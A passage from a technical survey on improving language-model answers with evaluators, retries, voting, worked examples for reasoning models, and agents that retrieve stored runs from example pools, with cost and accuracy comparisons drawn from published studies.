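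A program can also discard a rejected answer and start again from scratch, which avoids the risk of spoiling a right answer by revising it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false acceptances limit this method however many attempts it makes, because more attempts don't lower the chance that an accepted answer is wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let s = pa + (1 − p)f be the chance that the evaluator accepts an attempt. The chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts is

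(pa / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, this approaches pa/s, which is the share of a pool's examples that are correct. In the starting case, with p = 0.8, a = 0.9 and f = 0.4, the limit is 90%. Lowering a to 0.8 reduces the limit only to 89%, so false rejections matter little as long as the program can keep trying.

Wrongly rejected answers matter a great deal when there is only one attempt. At N = 1 the formula gives 72%, less than the 80% the model would score with no evaluator, because the program returns nothing when the evaluator rejects a correct answer. Iyengar found the same effect in a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. A single run fixed 32.5% of the bugs, but only 25.1% after a model screened the patches and threw out some good ones. The best policy was to use no evaluator with one run, a lenient one with two runs and a stricter one with four or more.

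The 90% limit also depends on every question being equally hard. If the model instead always answers the same three-quarters of the questions correctly and solves the rest 20% of the time, its average accuracy is still 80%. But only 36% of the accepted answers to the hard questions are right, so the overall limit falls to 84%.

A builder can avoid this problem by attempting each question once and dropping it if the evaluator rejects the answer. Then 10% of the pool's answers are still wrong, because many of the hard questions never get in. If the builder instead retries until every question has an accepted answer, 16% are wrong. A loop can't drop hard questions in the same way, since each one comes from a user who wants an answer.

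Stroebl and colleagues measured how much retrying helps when the evaluator can pass wrong programs. They used the ordinary tests in HumanEval and MBPP as the evaluator, and much larger sets of tests to check which programs were actually correct. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and after that a growing share of the programs that pass the ordinary tests are wrong.

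Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed, even though Iyengar found that tests catch a weak model's errors more reliably. On HumanEval, 1.5% of wrong programs by the small model Vicuna-7B passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Both results can hold because weak models write many more wrong programs. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

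### Asking more judges

Real judges are about as error-prone as the one in the starting case. Iyengar used published verdicts by eight language models on answers to MATH-500. On average, a judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, 12% of the examples in a pool would be wrong if 80% of the answers judged were right (p = 0.8), and 56% would be wrong if only 30% were right (p = 0.3).

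Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. About a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict therefore raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of right answers from 93% to 96%, and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on how many answers there were to choose from.

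The judges' error rates also varied with the difficulty of the question. A builder who tests a judge on easy questions and then uses it on hard ones could easily misestimate how many errors the pool contains.

### Iter-CoT's evaluator test

Sun and colleagues faced these problems when they built pools without labels in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thoughts Prompting with Iterative Bootstrapping in Large Language Models*. GPT-4 judged 87.5% of the answers correctly during construction. The researchers consider the resulting number of wrong examples acceptable, but they don't report how many of GPT-4's errors were false acceptances and how many were false rejections.

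That division matters because Iter-CoT collects hard questions. In the revision experiment on GSM8K, one round of revision fixed about 24% of the model's wrong answers. If 24% of the revised answers are right (p = 0.24) and GPT-4 misjudged right and wrong answers equally often, a single check would leave 31% of the pool wrong. Iter-CoT checks each answer again after the summary, which would reduce the wrong share to 6% if errors in the two checks were independent. But a judge that has accepted a mistake once will probably accept it again in the summary, so the real share of wrong answers could be much higher.

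With GPT-3.5-turbo, the average final result over the ten datasets was only 0.4 points lower than with labels. Sun and colleagues suggest that the examples GPT-4 misjudged tend to be hard and may still be useful. They didn't test this, but it would fit their other experiments, in which wrong examples had a mild effect.

Another experiment used three models, each as both solver and evaluator. All three solvers were more accurate with better evaluators. When the solver was Llama-2-70B-Chat, GPT-4 judged 89.2% of its answers correctly, ChatGPT 73.4%, and Llama itself 54.8%. An evaluator that accepts every answer is right as often as the solver is, so Llama's judgement may have been little better than no check. Evaluators tended to judge the answers of weaker solvers more accurately.

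Sun and colleagues' results suggest that their call for an evaluator stronger than the solver is too strict. GPT-4 averaged 89.5% on four datasets with hand-written examples. Iter-CoT raised this average to 93.1% with labels and to 91.6% when GPT-4 judged its own answers, so self-judging achieved more than half of the gain from labels.

A stronger evaluator is easier to afford when building a pool than when checking live answers. If each check costs one cent, 150 checks during construction cost $1.50, while checking one answer for each of 10,000 live queries costs $100. A user who can pay for a stronger model on every query could have it answer the question instead.

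### Programs, tests and trained verifiers

Some evaluators can work on live queries without a label. A proof checker is the most reliable, because it never accepts an invalid proof. It may fail to confirm a valid one, for instance if it runs out of time, but Stroebl and colleagues regard that as a minor problem because the program can generate another proof. A loop with a proof checker can therefore keep trying without being limited by false acceptances. However, few everyday questions come in a form that a proof checker can process.

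Code is usually judged by running tests, which can miss errors in cases they don't cover. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Tests that a model writes for itself can be even weaker, as Reflexion's drop in accuracy on MBPP showed. Someone building a pool of worked code examples can write more tests or read the programs, whereas a loop has to rely on the tests available when the query arrives.

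A verifier trained to judge answers can do better than a prompted model. Mirzaei cites a study in which a trained verifier beat majority voting at around 7 billion parameters, while an untrained model of that size only matched it. But a method that works on one kind of question may not work on another. Iyengar tested a score called Weaver, which combines the verdicts of many judges and trained scoring models. Picking the answer with the highest score reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for judges alone. On GPQA, the same method reached only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

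A trained verifier also needs recalibration when the solver changes. Iyengar compared 19 scoring models on answers by an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. The difference disappeared when the pass mark was set separately for each solver so that 90% of its right answers passed. This calibration requires labelled answers. Zhang's method also requires them, to train a small program that predicts which first answers are worth revising. That program raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 86.0%, whereas revising every answer lowered it to 72.3%. With another model on Corr2Cause, the program prevented revisions that would have raised accuracy by almost 28 points.

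Developers can also decide how much weight to give a doubtful verifier. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), the program favours answers in proportion to

P · V^α

where P is the probability that the model writes the answer, V is the verifier's score and α is the degree of trust. If the logarithm of V is off by δ, the logarithm of the product is off by αδ, so more trust amplifies the verifier's mistakes along with its knowledge. *FUSE* (2026) addresses a related difficulty, which is how to combine several verifiers without any labels when their reliability varies from query to query.

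Loops and pools are vulnerable to different evaluator errors, so the best pass mark for one is usually wrong for the other. A loop that revises its answers should reject an answer only when the evaluator is fairly confident it contains a mistake. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes such an evaluator. One component identifies possible errors in a solution, and another votes on whether each is real. The developer sets a limit on false rejections, and the system tries to catch as many wrong solutions as it can within that limit. The builder of a pool should instead accept an example only when the evaluator is nearly certain it is correct, because replacing discarded good examples takes little more than extra model calls.

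## Do models trained to reason still need loops or examples?

Models trained to reason need a loop less often, because they can draft, check and revise an answer within one call. They still need one when the answer depends on a search result or the outcome of an action. Worked examples often lower these models' accuracy on hard mathematics, but can still help when they show a convention or rule that the prompt doesn't state.

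### Revision inside a single call

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on an open reasoning model, describes how this ability can arise. During training, the model attempted hard questions, and a program rewarded it for right answers. The model began to check and reconsider its own work, even in a first version that had no human-written solutions to imitate. The evaluator therefore runs during training, and the trainer, like someone building a pool of worked examples, can choose questions with known answers before any user asks a question.

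Revising within one reply avoids the cost of resending earlier text, but the replies are long. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B averaged 8,003 reasoning tokens per problem on MATH-500. At the earlier example's price of $5 per million output tokens, that comes to 4 cents per problem, more than twice the cost of the six-step loop. Eight examples of 300 tokens would add only 0.24 cents. Examples therefore probably affect a reasoning model's cost mainly by making its reasoning longer or shorter.

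### Thinking budgets and explicit reflection

With some models, developers can set a thinking budget, which limits the tokens the model may use for internal reasoning. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2025) compared such budgets with rounds of reflection, in which the model is prompted again to reconsider its answer. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 74% with neither, 86% after one reflection and 88% after three. With a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens it scored 93%, at 2.2 cents and 28 seconds per problem. With a budget of 1,024 tokens it scored lower than with a single reflection, which took the same time.

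The test probably overstates the benefit of reflection. The first prompt asked only for the answer, while the reflection prompt told the model to think step by step, so some of the 12-point gain may have come from writing out the working for the first time. That would also explain why no model in this test changed a right answer to a wrong one, which happened often in the self-correction studies. The larger budget beat three reflections by only five problems, which could be chance.

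Results on other tasks were mixed. Three reflections beat both thinking budgets at writing database queries, but took more than 35 seconds. The larger budget gave the best translation result of any Claude setting. On film reviews, a thinking budget did about as well as one reflection but cost more.

Butler and colleagues also tested a reflection loop at Lounge by Zalando, an online fashion retailer that adapts its marketing texts for different countries. A second model commented on each draft. In a blind test, copywriters found 46 problems in the French texts written with the loop and 384 in those written without it. The texts had to follow rules about legal terms and how to address customers, which probably gave the second model something definite to check. They didn't try a larger thinking budget on this task, so a single call with a larger one might have done as well.

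### Smaller gains from voting

Extra attempts help little when a model already gets nearly everything right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, gave Gemini 2.5 models up to 20 attempts per question. Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, or one question out of 250, while using about 20 times the tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 attempts. In the original 2022 experiments by Wang and colleagues, self-consistency raised scores by 12 to 18 points on benchmarks such as GSM8K.

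Raising accuracy from 98% to 99.6% removes four-fifths of the errors, and three attempts were enough to remove three-fifths. Loo concludes that voting is now wasteful on problems like these, but whether it is worth the money depends on how serious a mistake would be. Flash-Lite's score on MATH-500 fell slightly after 15 attempts, which Loo attributes to noise from the additional answers. The method may be partly responsible, because it had a model read the attempts and choose an answer instead of having a program count votes.

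Voting still helps reasoning models on harder problems. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. A vote among 32 attempts raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 62%.

### Worked examples that lower accuracy

*DeepSeek-R1* gave an early warning that few-shot prompts consistently made the model worse. It advised users to describe the problem and the output format without giving examples. Wang and colleagues cite similar advice from OpenAI, whose guide to its o-series models recommended against chain-of-thought prompts. OpenAI's advice doesn't settle whether to include examples, since a prompt can ask for step-by-step reasoning without including examples.

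Older examples may have done harm because they were worse than what a reasoning model writes by itself. *From Harm to Help* tested this explanation by using long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 as examples. For each question, a program retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put their solutions in the prompt. The paper tested three small Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

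Every model did worse with examples. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. Even the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions lost accuracy when given more of those solutions as examples.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the model copies steps from a problem that only looks similar. In their illustration, the question is about numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example splits the same digits into two groups with sums of around 18, and the model concludes that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. This is a poor illustration because the conclusion is correct. No other pair of sums passes the test for divisibility by 11, though the model still needed to make the last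 digit even.

The second explanation is that the model fails to adapt a useful strategy. In one question, people must sit in a row of chairs so that nobody has neighbours on both sides. The example lists forbidden pairs of neighbours, and the model should have adapted this by listing forbidden groups of three. Instead, it assumed that no two people could sit next to each other.

These cases don't show how common either error is. The researchers also had the model write its reasoning with the example in its prompt, then removed the example before the final answer. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary one-example prompting but lower than with no examples, so at least some of the harm occurs during the reasoning.

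Length may be a third cause. The solutions used as examples for AIME averaged about 6,900 tokens, including the final answer, so three would take up nearly 21,000. If the study's 32,000-token limit applied to this test, the model had only about 11,000 tokens left for its own work. Long prompts can also shorten reasoning even when there is plenty of room. In *Reasoning Shift*, long additional input cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH-500 by 53%, compared with 19% for its replies with thinking mode off.

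Short excerpts also reduce accuracy, so length can't be the whole explanation. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B the first 256 tokens of three related solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 58.6% to 40.8%.

### Insight-to-Solve

*From Harm to Help* proposes a method called Insight-to-Solve, which turns an example into advice before the model uses it:

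1. The model compares the example question with the new one, without solving either.
2. It reads the example's solution and notes which strategies should carry over.
3. It solves the new question using the comparison and the notes, without seeing the example's solution.

An extended version, I2S+, also runs up to three rounds in which the model suggests corrections to its reasoning, reviews them and applies the best one. The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2025.

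| Model | No examples | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |

Insight-to-Solve beat a vote of three by 1 to 3 points here, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on GPQA. Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of calls that include the question, but did not match the number of tokens. The model writes three full solutions for a vote of three, while for Insight-to-Solve it writes one solution and two sets of notes but has to read a long example.

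It is also unclear how much the examples contributed. Self-Refine used no examples from the collection, yet it scored 56.7% with the 14-billion-parameter model, more than Insight-to-Solve. The largest gain, from 34% to 48%, came with GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points, or less than one problem.

The method loses much of a pool's cost advantage. Its first two steps depend on the new question, so nobody can do them in advance, and each query takes at least three calls. The retrieved example also changes from question to question, which prevents most prompt caching.

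### Short procedures prepared in advance

Wu and colleagues instead did this extraction while building the pool. A model split public solutions into smaller questions and wrote a short procedure for each, leaving out the calculations. This produced 32 million entries, with procedures averaging 208 tokens. When a query arrives, the reasoning model first describes the basic problem it needs to solve. A program then finds the closest entries and inserts each into a separate group of attempts.

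For comparison, Wu and colleagues gave the model the same number of attempts without procedures. In both cases, they kept the shorter half of the attempts. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-32B averaged 69.3% with the procedures and 63.8% without them across six sets of maths, science and programming problems. Excerpts from full solutions lowered the average to 54.6%.

On AIME 2025, the procedures raised accuracy to 76.7%. Ordinary web pages from a Google search did equally well on that set but averaged only 66.1% across all six sets. The six-set average is better evidence for the procedures than the AIME 2025 result, which comes from only 30 problems.

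This approach adds little text and needs no extra call to interpret an example. But the pool is very large, and accuracy generally improved as it grew, so a builder with a few dozen procedures probably won't see the same gain.

### Tasks where examples still help

More examples can help reasoning models even in mathematics. Chung and colleagues' results for geometry and number theory improved between 16 and 128 examples. Their comparison starts at 16, so part of the improvement could be recovery from a drop caused by the first few examples. They also used much shorter solutions than *From Harm to Help* did, and didn't choose them for similarity to the question.

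The gain also depended on the model's reasoning. When Chung and colleagues switched off Qwen3-14B's thinking mode with all 128 geometry examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 65.8%. The order of the examples mattered even when there were only 16. GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with a smooth order and 72.7% with a deliberately abrupt one.

Examples can also raise scores by showing the model how to present an answer. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a plain request for step-by-step work with a prompt containing three randomly chosen solutions that the model had written. The table shows accuracy (%) without and with the examples. MiddleMatch asks which name comes between two others in a list, and IFBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

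| Task | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
| MiddleMatch | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
| IFBench | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |

Gemma's gain on MATH-500 probably has little to do with mathematics. Gemma often failed to put its final answer in the required box, and automatically written instructions helped largely by reminding it to do so. The gains from these instructions shrank substantially when another model extracted the answers. Zhang and colleagues ran this check only on the instructions, but the same explanation may apply to the examples. If so, one sentence about the format, as DeepSeek recommends, would be a shorter remedy than a set of examples.

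Some conventions are harder to put into a sentence. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30, which contradicts DeepSeek's claim that examples consistently make the model worse. The model can presumably already recognise a favourable review, but needs examples that show where one level ends and the next begins.

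Newer models also benefit when the examples contain the rule. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could work out how a set of fruit names was connected and find the name two steps to the right. The added instruction only told them to complete the pattern. With reasoning off, GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 examples. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B improved from 81.9% with one example to 88.6% with four in thinking mode. With thinking off, it scored 89.9% with one example and 95.2% with four.

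A correct example isn't necessarily useful. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in examples and updated the answers to match. Accuracy could still fall substantially, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. Builders therefore need to test examples on the model and task they will use, even after checking every answer.

### Why tool-using loops persist

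More reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. DeepSeek-R1, which could not use a search engine when it came out, scored 97.3% on MATH-500 but only 30.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first version, trained by reinforcement learning alone, had scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, so the later stages of training didn't raise the score.

The same limit applies to actions. A model can reason about whether a program will run or a hotel has a free room, but finding out requires running the program or querying the booking system. Returning the result to the model takes either another call or a service that runs the tool while the model is still working on its reply, and both are loops. Reasoning models can therefore take over much of what Self-Refine did, but they can replace only the thoughts in ReAct and still need its observations.

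### Which older findings still apply

Hand-written examples greatly improved results on grade-school maths in 2022, but they no longer do, because current models solve those problems without them. The early finding that models can't correct their own reasoning without outside help doesn't apply to models trained to correct themselves within a reply. It still holds in part when a model gets a separate request to reconsider a finished answer. Such requests often lowered accuracy in the 2026 tests of open models.

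The Auto-CoT finding that similar examples can mislead a model has held up well. It came from experiments on GPT-3, but *From Harm to Help* and Chung and colleagues both found problems with similar examples in reasoning models.

Other findings still need testing. The evidence that Iter-CoT's revisions and final summaries make better examples comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, and none of these newer studies repeats that comparison. The same is true of the evidence that wrong examples do mild harm. Chung and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 did better with their own solutions that ended in wrong answers than with the correct solutions from the datasets, but they couldn't run the same test on Qwen3 because it made too few mistakes to fill a prompt.

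## What is gained when a loop retrieves examples from a pool?

An agent that has to act needs a loop, and the loop usually works better when the agent can also retrieve examples from a pool. In experiments from 2025, looking up its own past successes raised an agent's task completion rate by up to 16 percentage points, and a cheap model with a pool matched an expensive model without one on simulated household tasks. The financial savings are less certain, because the published break-even figures don't account for prompt caching. Shorter forms of stored experience, such as written lessons, have produced mixed results.

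### Looking up examples at every step

The original ReAct agent saw the same example runs throughout a task. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, gave a similar agent a pool of trajectories to search as it worked. On ALFWorld, if the task is to heat an egg and put it on a table, the loop runs as follows:

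1. The program finds stored runs with similar goals. The model reads their plans and writes its own.
2. The simulator describes the room, and the model writes a thought about what to do next.
3. The program searches the pool again, comparing the goal, the plan and the new thought with those in the stored runs. It puts excerpts from the six closest runs in the prompt.
4. The model chooses an action and the simulator carries it out. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the agent finishes or reaches 30 steps.

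The program measures closeness by averaging the cosine similarities for the goal, plan and thought. It finds the most similar step in each chosen run and returns a window of about five steps around it.

Searching by thought makes sense because a thought like "I have the egg, so now I need the microwave" would be much the same in two kitchens, even if their descriptions were very different. It may also avoid some of the trouble that Auto-CoT had with similar examples, because a thought describes what the agent is trying to do and so is probably a better guide to the method needed than the wording of a question.

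### Storing the agent's own successes

Sarukkai and colleagues started each pool with a few human-written runs, 18 for ALFWorld. GPT-4o-mini then worked through a set of training tasks, and the program added every successful run to the pool. It left out failed runs because it is hard to tell which of their steps were at fault. Besides ALFWorld, the tests used InterCode-SQL, where the agent queries a database to answer a question, and Wordcraft, a game of combining elements to make new ones. The table gives success rates in per cent on separate test tasks.

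| Agent | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written runs only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| The same, best of two attempts | 87 | 78 | 62 |
| The same, best of three attempts | 92 | 80 | 64 |
| Own successful runs added | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Best pools copied | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| Best examples selected | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Both kinds of selection | 93 | 82 | 69 |

Adding the agent's own runs to the pool helped about as much as allowing two or three attempts at each task. "Best of three" counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so it assumes an evaluator that can recognise the successful one. The agent with the larger pool made a single attempt and needed an evaluator only during training, when the simulator reported whether each run had succeeded.

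On ALFWorld and InterCode-SQL, both agents retrieved six examples at a time, so the gain came from having better examples to choose from. On Wordcraft, the larger pool also supplied more examples, because the agent could retrieve ten and people had written fewer than ten. The gain on ALFWorld was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o, which reached 88% with only human-written examples.

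Building the larger pool took 3,500 training tasks. A program that could recognise success and stop there, with a limit of two or three attempts, would need 1.3 to 1.4 attempts per ALFWorld task on average. If every run takes the same amount of compute, the pool saves 0.3 to 0.4 of a run per task by comparison, and it would take roughly 9,000 to 13,000 tasks to save as many runs as were used to build it. Failed runs probably take longer than successful ones, which would lower that number. Most of the improvement came early, though. The agent already reached 84% with 100 training tasks, and a pool of that size would make up for the runs used to build it within a few hundred tasks.

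On Wordcraft, an agent that started with an empty pool improved steadily, but after 4,000 training tasks it still hadn't caught up with the one that started with a handful of human-written runs.

### Why some pools turn out better than others

Sarukkai and colleagues built five pools in the same way from the same tasks, but the resulting agents differed noticeably in accuracy. The model's replies vary at random, so each pool starts with slightly different successes. Those successes then serve as examples for later runs, which amplifies the differences.

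One remedy was to grow five pools side by side and compare them after 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks, and so on. Each time, the program replaced the worst pool with a copy of the best. Another was to score each stored run τ by how often the agent succeeded when it used that run as an example:

Q(τ) = Σ o_i · f_i(τ) / Σ f_i(τ)

Here o_i is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 if it failed, and f_i(τ) is the number of times it retrieved run τ during that task. If the agent retrieved a run six times in a task it completed and twice in one it failed, the run scores 6/8, or 0.75. For each training task, the program kept only the highest-scoring successful run from the five pools. Some successful runs scored badly because the agent had succeeded despite a poor decision, which it then repeated when it used the run as an example.

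A score like this can penalise a good example if the agent retrieves it mostly for hard tasks, and the deletion rule that Xiong and colleagues tested can do the same. Comparing only runs of the same training task should reduce the problem, because the agent would retrieve those runs in much the same situations.

Using both remedies added 3 to 5 points to the plain pool's results. That is a modest gain for five times as many training runs, and on ALFWorld it is close to the margin of error. With only 100 training tasks, the pool with both remedies reached 81%, below the plain pool's 84%, probably because each score was based on too few retrievals.

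### Handing difficult steps to a stronger model

Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, used the same kind of retrieval to save money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a set of training tasks, and its runs became the pool for GPT-4.1-mini, whose tokens cost 7.5 to 9.4 times less. At each step, GPT-4.1-mini read the retrieved excerpts and proposed an action three times. The program carried out the action if all three proposals agreed, and otherwise asked Claude to choose one.

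On ALFWorld, the proposals had to be identical. On AppWorld, the agent acts by writing code, and differently written programs can do the same thing, so GPT-4.1-mini also judged whether the proposals were equivalent. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 168 AppWorld tasks.

| Agent | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 89%, $0.059 | 83%, $0.59 |
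| GPT-4.1-mini, no examples | 18%, $0.018 | 28%, $0.051 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hand-off only | 63%, $0.025 | 41%, $0.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, examples only | 87%, $0.026 | 55%, $0.089 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, examples and hand-off | 96%, $0.024 | 66%, $0.17 |

On ALFWorld, most of the improvement came from the examples. With them, the small model handed over only 3.9% of its steps, or about two steps in every five tasks. Handing over these steps slightly lowered the cost because it shortened the average run. On AppWorld, the small model handed over 22% of its steps, which nearly doubled its cost, and it still fell well short of Claude. It did almost as well as Claude on the easiest third of the tasks (91% against 96%) but much worse on the hardest (43% against 71%).

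Choosing which steps to hand off by disagreement worked much better than choosing them at random only when the small model also had examples. On AppWorld, without examples, handing off a random 40% of steps gave 47% success at $0.23 per task, while choosing steps by disagreement gave 41% at a lower cost.

Agreement among the model's three proposals is only a rough sign that an action is right. Without examples, GPT-4.1-mini's proposals agreed on about 90% of ALFWorld steps, yet the agent failed more than a third of the tasks. All three proposals come from the same prompt, so a misleading example could produce the same wrong action in each.

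To find the break-even number, Sarukkai and colleagues divided the cost of Claude's training runs by the saving per task:

- **ALFWorld:** 500 runs cost $29.50, and each later task saves $0.035, so the pool pays for itself after 843 tasks.
- **AppWorld:** 147 runs cost $86.73, and each later task saves $0.42, so the pool pays for itself after 207 tasks.

The second figure does not account for the difference in quality. The combination saves $0.42 per AppWorld task but fails 17 more tasks per hundred than Claude alone. If a failed task costs more than about $2.50 to fix, Claude alone is cheaper. The ALFWorld pool could probably have been smaller, since 100 runs costing $5.90 were enough for 83.6% success without the hand-off.

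### A closer look at the savings

Examples made the small model's runs much shorter but didn't make them cheaper. On ALFWorld, the average run fell from 27 steps to 12, but input per step rose from about 1,500 tokens to about 5,200, so total input per run rose from 41,457 tokens to 61,966. The small model saves money relative to Claude because its price is lower, and the examples make it good enough to use.

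On ALFWorld, the combination and Claude are best treated as equally accurate when given the same examples, so the 96% also doesn't show that a small model with help is better than a large one. Claude reached 94% with those examples. The main results give 96% for the combination, but an appendix gives 94%, a difference of about three of the 134 tasks. If Claude's prompts and runs were as long as the small model's, Claude would cost about $0.16 per task with examples, and the combination would have matched its accuracy for less than a sixth of that price.

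The largest gap in the analysis is prompt caching, which Sarukkai and colleagues leave to future work. Caching saves a lot of money when a loop only adds text to the end of its prompt. If Claude's prompt grows steadily during a run, and the provider charges 10% of the normal price for repeated text and 125% for storing new text, Claude would cost about $0.15 per AppWorld task instead of $0.59, and about $0.025 per ALFWorld task instead of $0.059. Some of the ALFWorld prompts may be too short to cache, but the AppWorld prompts averaged more than 9,000 tokens.

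The small model would save much less from caching, because its prompt has new examples near the start at every step, which prevents most cache matches. On these assumptions the two approaches cost about the same, and Claude completes far more of the AppWorld tasks. The break-even numbers of 843 and 207 therefore apply only without caching.

A builder could get around this by retrieving examples once per run and keeping them in place. Sarukkai and colleagues tried that, using whole runs instead of excerpts, and accuracy was nearly the same as with retrieval at every step. Both methods scored 87% on ALFWorld, and on AppWorld retrieving once scored 54% against 55%. They recommend retrieval at every step because it was cheaper. On ALFWorld, the small model cost 43% as much as Claude with that method and 54% as much when it retrieved once. But that comparison also leaves out caching. Nearly all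 the text in the retrieve-once version is repeated from one step to the next, so a 50% discount on repeated text should make it the cheaper method.

Every agent in this study ran a loop, and the baseline was an expensive loop without a pool. The study therefore shows what a pool adds to a loop, but it doesn't test whether a pool and a single call could replace one. A single call wouldn't really work on ALFWorld and AppWorld, because the agent has to find out where things are before it can act.

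### Operations that no example shows

On AppWorld, GPT-4.1-mini with examples but no hand-off failed 53 tasks that Claude completed. Sarukkai and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Flash to find the step where the two runs diverged and judge whether the examples explained GPT-4.1-mini's choice. Gemini attributed the choice to the examples in 48 cases. In 33 of these, the examples had not shown something the task needed, such as how to use a particular function or recover from an error, and in four the examples were contradictory.

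One task was to remove some songs from a Spotify queue. The retrieved examples showed how to fetch the queue but not how to delete songs from it. Claude deleted the songs from back to front, so that removing one didn't change the positions of those still to be deleted. The small model had no example of deletion to follow and failed.

This fits Bhambri and colleagues' earlier finding that ReAct agents fail when their examples come from the wrong type of task. But 33 out of 48 is probably too high. The instructions asked Gemini what the examples had failed to teach, which invites it to blame the examples, and three examples will always leave something out. The researchers didn't check how often the examples also lacked a needed operation in runs that succeeded. A better test would be to add examples of the missing operations and rerun the failed tasks.

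If coverage is the main problem, a builder should choose varied training tasks, list the operations the agent may need, and make sure each appears in at least one stored run. Adding more runs of common tasks would help little with rare ones.

### Written lessons instead of full runs

Full runs are long, so many systems have the model write down lessons after each task and include those in later prompts instead of the run. Wu and colleagues found that, in maths, short procedures worked better than excerpts from full solutions, but for agents most evidence supports keeping the runs.

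*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares putting stored runs in the prompt with giving the same runs to one of three systems that condense experience. ACE adds lessons to a growing list, Agent Workflow Memory writes reusable workflows, and Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps rewriting a single sheet of notes. The table shows success rates in per cent for two of the models.

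| Task and model | No memory | All stored runs | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 64 |

Stored runs were clearly better than notes on ALFWorld, where tasks of the same type need nearly the same actions. On AppWorld the differences were smaller, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with ACE's lessons. The comparison doesn't control for cost, since a prompt containing every stored run is much longer than one containing a page of notes.

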